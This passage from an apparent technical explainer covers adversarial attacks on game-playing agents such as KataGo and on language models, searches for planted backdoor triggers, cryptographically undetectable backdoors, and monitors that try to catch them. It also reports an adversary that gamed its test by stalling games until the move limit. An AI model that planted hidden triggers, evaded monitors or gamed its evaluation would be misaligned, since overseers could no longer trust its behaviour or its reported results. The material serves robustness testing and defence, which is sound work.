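Strange behaviour alone rarely beat the runner. Blockers that moved at random or not at all each won less than 1% of their games. The adversary's success also depended on how freely it could move. In sumo, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three agents it faced fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less often than the best ordinary opponents did.

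Training the runner further against the adversary protected it from that adversary. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runner and found a new adversary that beat it, this time by physically getting in its way.

### AlphaZero-style agents for Go and chess

These robots were not especially skilled, so better training might have removed their weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues tested stronger agents by training their own versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by self-play and combines a neural network with tree search, and running their search-based adversary against them.

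The Go agent's network won every game against two established Go programs, even without search. The adversary still learned to beat the agent at every search setting, but it needed much more training when the agent searched more.

The exploit depended on how computers score the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then remove "dead" stones, which could not have escaped capture, before counting the score, but most computer versions count the board as it stands. The adversary kept playing until the board was almost full. The agent, whose network predicted a certain win, then passed and lost on the computer's count. In one position, the agent's search lowered its estimate for passing from 1.0 to 0.23, but by then it had examined passing so often that it passed anyway.

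The agent would have won these games under human scoring. The result is still a valid bound on the agent's worst-case value under the computer's rules, but we can infer little from it about how the agent would do under human rules.

In chess, the adversary beat a version of the agent saved after 50,000 training steps but none saved after 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think the adversary, whose network started out random, never won against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. Those versions were far from perfect, since even the fully trained agent could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5.

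### Training an adversary against KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo also learns by self-play and searches before each move. The amount of search is measured in visits, the number of positions KataGo examines. At 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players. By comparison, Wang and colleagues estimate that the AlphaZero agent in a later version of the tests by Timbers and colleagues played at least as well as a top-200 professional at 800 visits. The adversary in those tests won 65% of its games against the agent at 800 visits and 90% when the agent didn't search.

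The adversary could play only legal moves. During training, it could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program can query it in this way.

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's moves as training data so that it would learn to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. Like the adversary of Timbers and colleagues, it searches before each move and uses the frozen agent's network to choose the opponent's replies in that search.

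This search treats KataGo as if it didn't search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's search for every reply, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. Against KataGo at up to 128 visits, the final adversary did no better with the more accurate version than with the simpler one.

The adversary's network started out random, so it would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength. Wang and colleagues therefore began with an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary won often enough. Once the adversary could beat the latest network, they gradually raised KataGo's number of visits. The adversary could also learn from lost games, because they trained its network to predict more than the winner, including who would control each point on the board.

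The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. Its training took 20.4 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Like the adversary that beat the AlphaZero agent, it exploited the scoring rules, by getting KataGo to pass while behind on the computer's count. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while another move could change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

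### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the protected version of KataGo, and the new adversary learned a very different strategy. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

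This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, without the ban on passing. Apart from sampling error, KataGo's worst-case win rate at this setting is therefore at most 2.7%. A perfect player that took each colour half the time would win at least 50% of its games against any opponent, so KataGo's exploitability, averaged over both colours, is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

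More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won most games. It won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million. With so few games, the 72% figure is uncertain by about 12 points either way. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so this defence would be too slow for most users even if it worked.

Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (days on one V100 processor), which Wang and colleagues put at 14% of KataGo's own training. The adversary still loses to human amateurs, so it did not become a better Go player than KataGo.

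People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given that advantage would beat practically any opponent.

Other players have since used the attack against several more Go programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt. The adversary itself, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. An attacker may therefore be able to develop an exploit on an open program and use it against a closed one.

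KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness.

### Training KataGo on attack positions

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the updated networks, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

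In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) continued these tests with later networks. The original adversary never beat the December 2023 network, but after further training (fine-tuning) it won 92% of games. The fine-tuning took 8% of the computing used for the defence and changed the attack only slightly. The adversary's win rate still depended on how much KataGo searched, falling to 65% at 4,096 visits.

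Another adversary beat the same network without using a ring. To encourage it to explore, Tseng and colleagues started it from an early version of the original adversary, saved before that adversary learned the cyclic attack. After 6% as much training as KataGo, it won 91% of its games against the network at 512 visits, well above the 64 at which the network becomes superhuman.

In a gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. It then needs to capture one stone back but can't, because the rules forbid a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, and a group of the adversary's stones that should have died becomes safe. In a game on the web page *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. KataGo gave away two stones at move 344, did the same elsewhere on the board at move 366, and lost the game as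 a result.

During training, this adversary also learned to exploit the test setup. It dragged out games until they reached the move limit, when the software scored the unfinished board. At one point, 59% of games ended this way. Tseng and colleagues worried that the adversary might stall in positions it would lose if play continued. They began counting such games as losses and later increased the penalty, which eliminated the stalling. Without this correction, a high win rate in training might have reflected a fault in the test rather than a weakness in KataGo.

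In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the fine-tuned cyclic adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. But a cyclic adversary from the previous year was then fine-tuned for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits by getting KataGo to build a larger ring.

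Pelrine also tried these attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. The gift attack worked at one visit but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. The attack with the larger ring worked on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's training included few attack positions because its developer wanted to preserve its strength in ordinary games. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive defence. Starting from a 2022 network, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. While KataGo was being trained, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were against itself.

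Each version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training against. The final version also beat all the earlier adversaries and remained clearly superhuman, although it was slightly weaker than the original in ordinary play.

This robustness did not extend to new adversaries. Tseng and colleagues trained one that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo, starting again from the early version of the original adversary. It won 81% of its games against the final version at 512 visits, with less than 5% as much training. It too used a cyclic attack, with a long ring whose links look secure. When the adversary threatens a link, KataGo defends it and loses the whole ring, which it could have saved by capturing nearby stones.

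The rings in the nine rounds look much alike to a human player, and someone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against them all. KataGo, however, had to learn to defend against each variation separately.

Defending against a known adversary took far less computing than finding a new one. The nine defence stages took 282 GPU-days in total and the nine attack stages took 5,114, about 18 times as many. The computing needed to produce new attacks therefore limited how many KataGo could train against.

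### An agent with a different kind of network

KataGo and the other open programs that lost to the cyclic attack use convolutional networks, which analyse a board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network may learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go agent with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

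The agent is estimated to play about as well as the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals at 65,536. The original adversary, without further training, won 2.5% of its games against the agent at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, it won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the agent at 65,536 visits and found this attack the easiest to carry out.

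These results rule out convolutional networks as the only cause, though a much deeper transformer might still do better. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation, because an agent that plays only against opponents like itself may never explore positions that reveal its mistake. More self-play didn't remove the weakness, and the transformer agent became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it grew stronger during training.

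### What the defences improved

The table shows each adversary's win rate and its total training as a share of the agent's. The total includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from. Wang and colleagues measured the win rates in the first two rows. Tseng and colleagues measured the others and calculated the shares, using a higher estimate of KataGo's training than Wang and colleagues did.

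| Agent | Adversary | Adversary's win rate at the agent's number of visits | Adversary's training as a share of the agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
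| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic with a larger ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New cyclic | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Transformer agent | Fine-tuned cyclic | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

At high search, the defended versions of KataGo lost less often than the 2022 network, which still lost 72% of its games at 10 million visits. The new cyclic adversary in the seventh row almost stopped winning once KataGo searched eight times as much. But the 4% understates the remaining weakness, because the last adversary of the nine rounds won 42% of its games against the same version of KataGo at 65,536 visits, although it had trained against at most 512 visits.

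The rows also don't rank the networks reliably, because the adversaries differ in quality. The adversary with the larger ring won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, while the one trained specifically against that network won 27% despite about four times as much fine-tuning.

An adversary that plays each colour half of the time can win half of its games by running an identical copy of KataGo, so KataGo's worst-case win rate is at most 50%. Adversary win rates below 50% do not tighten this bound. They still matter because these adversaries needed much less training than KataGo and won because KataGo made mistakes that an amateur would avoid. The transformer agent's adversary is an exception on training, since it had more in total than the agent did, but the fine-tuning alone took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the agent.

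Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo networks only up to May 2024 and left out a larger design that KataGo introduced that month. KataGo's training site was still collecting games from volunteers in June 2025, and the program's release notes of May 2026 describe it as still improving. The results therefore don't show how exploitable the current networks are.

### Language models

Language models also do worse against trained attackers than their results on fixed test prompts suggest. An attacker trained against the frozen model can look for requests that the test prompts don't include. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that even models with careful safety training remain far from robust against attackers that adapt to them. They trained an attacker and a defender together, each learning from the other's latest behaviour. The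 resulting defender withstood strong adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models, and the attacker can be used to test other models.

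## Why does a failed search for an exploit prove so little?

A failed search shows that the adversaries a tester tried could not beat the agent. But the agent's worst case depends on the best possible adversary, and a search can run for a long time without finding one nearly as strong.

### An exploit 20 moves long

Suppose an adversary makes 20 moves in each game, with four choices for each move, and the agent fails against exactly one sequence of moves. Nothing the agent does before the end of the game shows how close the adversary is to that sequence.

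There are $4^{20}$ sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. An adversary that moves at random for a billion games has about a $10^9/4^{20}$, or 0.09%, chance of hitting the right one. The tester will almost certainly record a billion successes, even though an adversary that knows the sequence makes the agent fail every time.

Ordinary reinforcement learning hardly improves on this. It makes actions more likely when they lead to higher payoffs, but every game before the first win has the same payoff, so the adversary has nothing to learn from. If the agent instead lost a point after each correct move, the adversary could find the moves one at a time, in at most four tries each, or 80 games in all.

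The original problem is also easy once the model is written out. The state only has to record how many correct moves the adversary has made, so there are 21 states in a chain, numbered 0 to 20, plus a safe state for games that already contain a wrong move. In state 20 the agent has failed, so the value is 1. In state 19, one of the four moves leads to state 20, so the value is also 1, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier state, back to state 0. After comparing 20 × 4 = 80 moves, the tester knows that the worst-case failure probability is 1.

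Each extra move adds one state to the chain but multiplies the number of sequences by four. At a million games per second, trying every 20-move sequence would take about 13 days, and trying every 30-move sequence would take more than 36,000 years.

The short calculation depends on knowing how the agent keeps track of the adversary's progress. A tester who can only play against the agent can't tell which histories lead to the same state. The model then needs a separate state for every history, so building it takes as long as trying every sequence.

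### Sampling error and search error

Let $\hat\sigma$ be the adversary that a search produced, and $\bar{x}$ the agent's average payoff against it in $n$ test games. The gap between this measurement and the true worst case has two parts:

$$\bar{x} - W(\pi) = \underbrace{\big[\bar{x} - u(\pi,\hat\sigma)\big]}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{\big[u(\pi,\hat\sigma) - W(\pi)\big]}_{\text{search error}}$$

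More test games reduce the sampling error. If an adversary's true win rate is $q$, it wins none of $n$ games with probability $(1-q)^n$. This probability drops below 5% once $q$ exceeds

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An adversary that wins none of 1,000 games therefore has a true win rate of at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

The search error doesn't depend on $n$, so more games with the same adversary can't reduce it. In the 20-move game, a billion failed attempts put an upper bound of about three in a billion on the random adversary's success rate. That bound is correct, because the true rate is just under one in a trillion, but the search error is still almost 1.

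Similarly, in tests of KataGo, the original cyclic adversary won none of 50 games against a defended network, which limits its win rate to about 6%. After further training, it won 47% of its games. Both figures can be right because the further training produced a different adversary. Tseng and colleagues plot a 95% confidence interval around each win rate, but these intervals also cover only sampling error.

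Repeating the search gives some information about the search error. If a tester trains several adversaries from fresh random seeds and none of them wins, the same formula gives an upper limit on the probability that one more run would succeed. The 95% confidence limit is 63% after three failed runs, 14% after 20, and 1% after 300. This limit applies only to the training procedure that was used, so a different algorithm might still find an exploit on every run.

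### Why searches miss exploits

Timbers and colleagues attribute their adversary's failure against well-trained chess agents to a lack of early wins, as in the 20-move game. They suggest first training the adversary's network to predict the results of games between copies of the agent, so that it starts with some idea of which positions are good.

A search can also stall because its starting point gives it no direction to move in. Some methods look for the most damaging change to an agent's observations by starting from the true observation and repeatedly moving in the direction that changes the agent's output fastest. The gradient is zero at the true observation, so these methods add random noise to get away from it. Andam and colleagues found that the code for one standard defence made this noise far too small early in training, when the permitted changes are small. Other researchers had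 built on that code, so their programs had the same mistake.

Other searches stop at a strategy that no small change improves, although a very different strategy would win more. Three of the KataGo versions from the nine rounds of attack and defence seemed hard to beat until a later adversary beat them too, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck at such strategies. Short-sighted methods have a related problem, which is why local best response sometimes won less at poker when it could use more bet sizes.

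The results also depend on settings such as the learning rate and the amount of search. Timbers and colleagues tuned these settings for games with hidden information, where the number of simulations per move had a very large effect. They didn't have the resources to tune them for chess and Go, so they used the settings published for AlphaZero.

### 432 attackers against six agents

Andam and colleagues measured how much tuning matters for adversaries that alter the observations of simulated robots. They attacked six agents, each trained with a different defence, using 432 versions of one learned adversary. The versions covered every combination of a list of settings.

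For each agent, they listed the strongest 5% of attackers, about 22. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of attackers on both divided by the number on at least one. The overlap was low, so the settings that did the most damage to one agent mostly differed from those that did the most damage to another.

If developers test a new defence with attack settings that worked well against an older agent, the new agent may look robust only because nobody tuned the attack for it. Earlier studies tried between 30 and 216 configurations and often didn't report which settings they had tuned.

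In their main comparison, Andam and colleagues tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers of three kinds. One agent controlled a two-legged walking robot and earned a reward of 5,781 when nobody attacked it. The strongest of 600 attackers of one kind lowered the reward to 4,701, a loss of less than a fifth, while the strongest of 432 attackers of another kind lowered it to 1,624. A tester who used only the first kind would have trained 600 attackers and still missed most of the loss that the second kind caused.

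Averaging over attackers also hides weaknesses. When Andam and colleagues ranked five agents by mean or median reward, an agent that collapsed under some attacks came first, ahead of one that never collapsed. They recommend reporting the minimum reward, or the average over the most damaging few percent of attackers.

Testers with a small budget can choose configurations at random. Seven random choices have a 30% chance of including one from the strongest 5%, and 56 have a 94% chance. When Andam and colleagues tried this on one type of agent, random choices never beat the full list, but they came closer as the number of choices rose. The full evaluation of six defences took about 8,300 processor-hours for each type of robot. The low overlap in these robot tasks doesn't show how much settings would carry over in other games.

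### Searching for planted triggers

Researchers can plant an exploit and measure how often a search misses it. A planted exploit is called a backdoor, and whatever sets it off is the trigger.

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) searched for triggers in simulated robots that compete in pairs. Each agent had learned to imitate both winning play and rapid failure. It normally played well, but it failed quickly after its opponent made a particular series of movements, 25 steps long by default. The tester knew neither the movements nor the length of the series.

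Guo and colleagues trained an adversary with PPO and rewarded it for the agent's losses. The adversary moved for 10 or 40 steps, depending on the game, then stood still for another 50, because a triggered agent takes a while to fail. For each type of robot and game, they tested 50 agents with triggers and 50 without. They classified every agent correctly when they used several random starting conditions, but accuracy fell to about 80% in three of the games when they used only one.

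The movements that the adversary found often looked different from the planted ones. An agent that learns a trigger from examples may also react to similar movements, which makes the trigger easier to find. Suppose the agent in the 20-move game failed whenever at least 15 moves matched the trigger. About one random attempt in 260,000 would then make it fail, or about 3,800 in a billion.

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) compared Guo and colleagues' trained adversary with random moves and with a tree search that concentrates on promising sequences. It tested them on two kinds of robot and a simulated controller for a mobile phone network. The table gives the share of searches that found a trigger within 1,000 games.

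| Agent with a planted trigger | Random moves | Trained adversary | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid robot | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network controller, trigger almost always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network controller, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network controller, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Every agent in the table had a trigger, so every failed search missed one that existed. For the controllers in the last row, the trained adversary missed the trigger 88% of the time.

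These rates determine how much a failed search should lower a tester's estimate of the chance that a controller has a trigger. Suppose that one in ten network controllers has a trigger of the kind in the last row, and that searches never raise false alarms. If the trained adversary finds nothing, the probability that the controller has a trigger falls from 10% to 8.9%. If the tree search finds nothing, the probability falls to 2.9%.

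Testers can estimate such rates for their own search by planting weaknesses in copies of the agent and counting how many the search finds. The rates apply only to weaknesses like the planted ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss rare triggers, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to attackers who adapt to it.

### Triggers that no efficient search can find

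Cryptography allows a dishonest developer to plant a trigger that no feasible search will find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove this for classifiers, models that assign each input to a category. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

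One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. The company alters the model so that it changes its answer whenever certain digits of the input form a valid signature for the rest. To find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, a tester would have to forge a signature. So if the signature scheme is secure, no efficient test that only queries the model can find such an input. Even someone who has seen several of these inputs can't make a new one.

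This construction works for any classifier, but a tester who can read the model's code might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that stay hidden from a tester who has the complete model and its training data. They prove this for two training methods, random Fourier features and a network with one hidden layer of randomly chosen units. The company follows the method but draws the initial random numbers from a specially prepared distribution. To detect this, a tester would have to solve problems that researchers believe are hard. For random Fourier features, these are problems about lattices, and for the one-hidden-layer network, they are about finding hidden groups in large graphs.

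The results therefore assume that the trainer is malicious, the tester has limited computing power and certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. They aren't evidence that honest training produces undetectable triggers.

Undetectable backdoors limit what a test of a finished model can establish. Suppose a training method always produced classifiers that nobody could fool with small changes to the input. If a malicious trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, someone with the key can fool the backdoored classifier on every input, but no efficient test can tell it from an honestly trained one. The bank could demand proof that the company ran the method correctly with honest random numbers, but producing such a proof takes much more computation than training. Training the model further may not help either, because signature backdoors can survive it.

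Exact calculation avoids this problem when the states can be listed, because a tester who queries the agent in every state finds any trigger among them. In these proofs, an efficient test is one whose running time is polynomial in the length of the input. Checking every possible input is not efficient in this sense, since an input of 300 yes-or-no variables has $2^{300}$ possible values.

The proofs cover models that make a single decision, while the evidence for agents that act over many steps comes from experiments like those of Guo and colleagues. But a secret trigger can also be spread over many moves. Suppose the agent in the earlier example waits for a sequence of 64 moves instead of 20. It stores only a scrambled version of the sequence, computed with a function that is practically impossible to reverse, as computers do with passwords. Someone reading the program would see the check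 but could not work out the moves. The chain of states no longer helps, because the agent can't count correct moves as they come. It has to remember every move until the end, and there are $4^{64}$ possible sequences, about 3 × 10³⁸.

Testers who can't find a trigger in advance may still be able to recognise it when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a monitor that sees the full model and one input. The attacker has to insert a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger while changing the model's answers on very few other inputs. The monitor learns from random examples what the model normally does, predicts its answer to the given input, and raises an alarm if the actual answer differs. The random examples rarely include the changed inputs, so the prediction usually matches what the model would have answered without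 the backdoor.

This works efficiently for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. For general programs of polynomial size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient monitor can work reliably, assuming that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that any two with the same behaviour look alike.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a result more favourable to the defender for backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of training examples. Such a backdoor works only if the training procedure learns the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule. The attacker can't use this method to plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard to learn. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid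 this limit by tampering with the training's random numbers or the model itself. Kaneko's defender also needs examples of working triggers, which a tester whose search has failed doesn't have.

### Is the effort needed to find an exploit a better measure?

Timbers and colleagues argue that the difficulty of learning to exploit an agent is a measure of its strength. Almost every imperfect chess program that never randomises loses to some sequence of moves and is therefore maximally exploitable, whether it plays like a beginner or a champion. The amount of training an adversary needs to find such a sequence can distinguish weak programs from strong ones.

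Tseng and colleagues similarly measure how much computing it takes to train an adversary that beats the agent, which they call training-compute robustness. They also consider whether the agent makes losing blunders that a human would avoid, and whether it can overcome its weaknesses by searching more.

But the effort depends on the search method as well as the agent. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on the humanoid robot, the trained adversary needed an average of 765 steps to find a trigger, and the tree search needed 46. Measuring the effort with the trained adversary alone would have overestimated it by a factor of about 17. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the effort an attacker needs. An operator wants a lower bound, but experiments can't supply one because someone may think of a faster method.

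The results also depend on the conditions of the test. Tseng and colleagues trained a new cyclic adversary against the nine-round version of KataGo. After 500 GPU-days, it won over 60% of games when KataGo examined 256 positions per move. The original adversary had needed more training than that to beat the undefended network, so by this measure the defence achieved little. But when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, the adversary's progress levelled off after 1,401 GPU-days at a win rate of only 4%.

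An exploit also takes much less effort to repeat than to find. A tester who works through the sequences of the 20-move game needs about 550 billion attempts on average, but anyone who learns the successful sequence needs only one game. The cyclic attack on KataGo took thousands of GPU-days to discover, but a skilled player can now carry it out without a computer.

Search effort is therefore most useful for comparing agents that testers have attacked with the same methods, budgets and starting points. It can also help an operator judge the risk from attackers whose means are similar to the testers', as long as nobody has published an exploit.

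### What a tester can claim after finding nothing

When a search finds no exploit, the result supports a claim about that search, so the claim has to describe the search. The table gives such a description for an invented test.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Class of adversary | Networks trained with PPO that see the whole state and make only legal moves |
| Access to the agent | Can play against a frozen copy but cannot read its weights or action probabilities |
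| Computing | 20 million steps per adversary, starting from random networks |
| Tuning | 60 random configurations tried on this agent, then 20 new runs with the best one |
| Result | None of the 20 adversaries won any of 1,000 new games |

To cover 20 adversaries at once with 95% confidence, the tester needs 99.75% confidence for each. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that none of the 20 has a true win rate above 0.6%. A separate calculation shows, also with 95% confidence, that another run of the same procedure has at most a 14% chance of producing an adversary above that rate. If the tester also planted known weaknesses in copies of the agent, the report should give the share that the search found.

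The table does not support the claim that the agent loses at most 0.6% of its games, because that claim covers every adversary, including those that train for longer, use a different algorithm or can read the agent's weights.

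## Can a guarantee be had without examining the whole game?

A tester can prove a bound without examining the whole game if the calculation assumes the worst about the unexamined part. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) introduced certificates of this kind for games with hidden information. A tester can also train a neural network to estimate the agent's risk in every state, and then prove that the estimates are never too low.

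### Cutting the game off

The tester explores part of the game tree and stops. At each point $h$ where exploration stopped, the tester needs a lower bound $\alpha(h)$ on the agent's payoff that holds whatever happens next. For example, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, $\alpha(h)=0$ works. The tester replaces everything beyond $h$ with a single ending that pays the agent $\alpha(h)$, then computes the adversary's best response in the shortened game.

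Let $\alpha(\pi,\sigma)$ be the agent's expected payoff in the shortened game. The real game never pays the agent less, so

$$u(\pi,\sigma) \;\ge\; \alpha(\pi,\sigma) \;\ge\; \min_{\sigma'} \alpha(\pi,\sigma') \quad\text{for every adversary } \sigma$$

The last term is therefore a proven lower bound on the agent's worst-case value. Computing it takes time proportional to the size of the explored part, even if the rest of the game is infinite.

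Suppose the adversary earns 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise. If games that stay in the explored part give the adversary at most 0.10 on average, and it can reach unexplored branches with probability at most 0.01, then the agent fails with probability at most 0.10 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.11. The best-response calculation may give a lower figure, because the policy that earns 0.10 in the explored part may not be the one that leaves that part most often.

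The 0.01 figure must hold for every adversary, so the tester can skip only branches that the agent or chance makes unlikely. If the tester skips one of the adversary's opening moves, the adversary can choose that move every time, and the bound rises to 1. Partial exploration therefore doesn't help with the 20-move exploit from the previous section, because any sequence the tester skips might be the one that works.

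The bound doesn't depend on how the agent behaves in the unexplored part of the game, because the calculation already assumes the worst there. The tester never has to query the agent in those positions, which saves time when the agent is slow, and the bound still holds if the agent changes only in those positions.

Zhang and Sandholm certify a pair of policies, one for each seat. They also give each cut-off point an upper limit $\beta(h)$ on the first player's payoff. If the policies are $x$ and $y$, their certificate bounds the sum of the two exploitabilities by

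$$\max_{x'} \beta(x',y) - \min_{y'} \alpha(x,y')$$

For one frozen agent in the first seat, the second term is enough to bound its worst-case value. The first term is an upper bound on the game value, so it is needed only to show that the agent is close to perfect play. Any policy $y$ gives a valid upper bound, though a weak one makes it loose.

### Choosing what to explore

Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm starts with only the first position. In each round, it solves the shortened game twice, once with the limits $\alpha$ and once with $\beta$. It then takes each player's best policy under the limits most favourable to that player, and explores the cut-off points that the players would reach by using these policies against each other. If they would reach none, the algorithm stops with an exact certificate.

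Because the agent is frozen, each round needs only one best-response calculation. The tester finds the adversary's best response in the shortened game, explores the cut-off points it reaches, and repeats. If the best response reaches no cut-off points, the adversary can earn the same payoff in the real game, so the bound is exact. The tester can also stop earlier and keep the latest bound.

Suppose the adversary has two opening moves and the tester has explored neither, so the bound on the failure probability is 1. The tester explores the first move and finds that it leads to failure at most 20% of the time. The best response then takes the unexplored second move, so the bound is still 1. When the tester explores the second move and finds that it leads to failure at most 15% of the time, the bound drops to 0.2.

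### When a small part of the game is enough

In a game with no chance and no hidden information, a certificate can be much smaller than the game. If the players alternate, with $b$ options at each of $d$ moves, the game has $N=b^d$ endings. Alpha-beta search, a standard method for chess programs, skips moves that cannot change the result. With ideal move ordering, it proves the game value after examining about $\sqrt N$ positions.

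The game tree for a frozen agent that never randomises has the same number of endings, about $b^{d/2}=\sqrt N$, because only the adversary's moves branch. For Go, that is still far too many to check.

An agent that randomises makes more branches possible. If the adversary learns little during play, sampling can reduce the work. The tester makes all the agent's random choices in advance, which gives a policy that never randomises, and repeats this $k$ times. A lemma by Zhang and Sandholm implies that, for payoffs between 0 and 1, an even mixture of the sampled policies earns within $\varepsilon$ of the real agent's payoff against every adversary at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

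$$k \;\ge\; \frac{D^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

Here $N$ is the number of nodes, and $D$ measures how much the adversary can learn, as the largest number of different final sequences of actions and observations that one fixed adversary plan can produce. In a game with a million nodes and an adversary that learns nothing, $D$ is 1, and about 3,500 policies are enough for $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$. With $D=100$, the formula requires 35 million. The tester computes a best response to the mixture and subtracts 0.05 from the agent's payoff.

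### A coin game that needs most of its tree

Hidden information can rule out small certificates. In Zhang and Sandholm's example, the players repeat matching pennies. In each round, both secretly choose heads or tails, and the adversary wins if it matches the agent's choice. Only the adversary learns afterward what the other player chose. The game has $T$ rounds, each worth $1/T$, and $N=4^T$ endings.

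Suppose the frozen agent tosses a fair coin in every round of a ten-round game, so any adversary wins half the rounds on average, for a score of 0.5. Suppose also that the tester has explored beyond at most a quarter of the positions that can arise after eight rounds. An adversary that also tosses coins is equally likely to reach each of these positions, so it leaves the explored part in at least three quarters of games. In those games, the calculation must assume that the adversary wins both remaining rounds, although it would win only one on average. The extra round adds 0.1 to the score, so the bound is too high by at least 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075.

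To do better, the tester has to explore more than 16,384 positions after the eighth round, compared with $\sqrt N = 1{,}024$. With 100 rounds and the same precision, it has to explore more than $4^{79}$ positions, compared with $\sqrt N = 4^{50}$. Zhang and Sandholm prove that any certificate for this game with a gap of $\varepsilon$ needs at least about $N^{1-c\varepsilon}$ nodes for some constant $c$. An agent close to perfect play has to be unpredictable in nearly every round, so it spreads its play over almost all the branches.

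This limit applies to certificates built from a game tree, which keeps every history separate. A tester who knows that the agent's coin tosses don't depend on the past can merge the histories and solve an MDP with one state per round.

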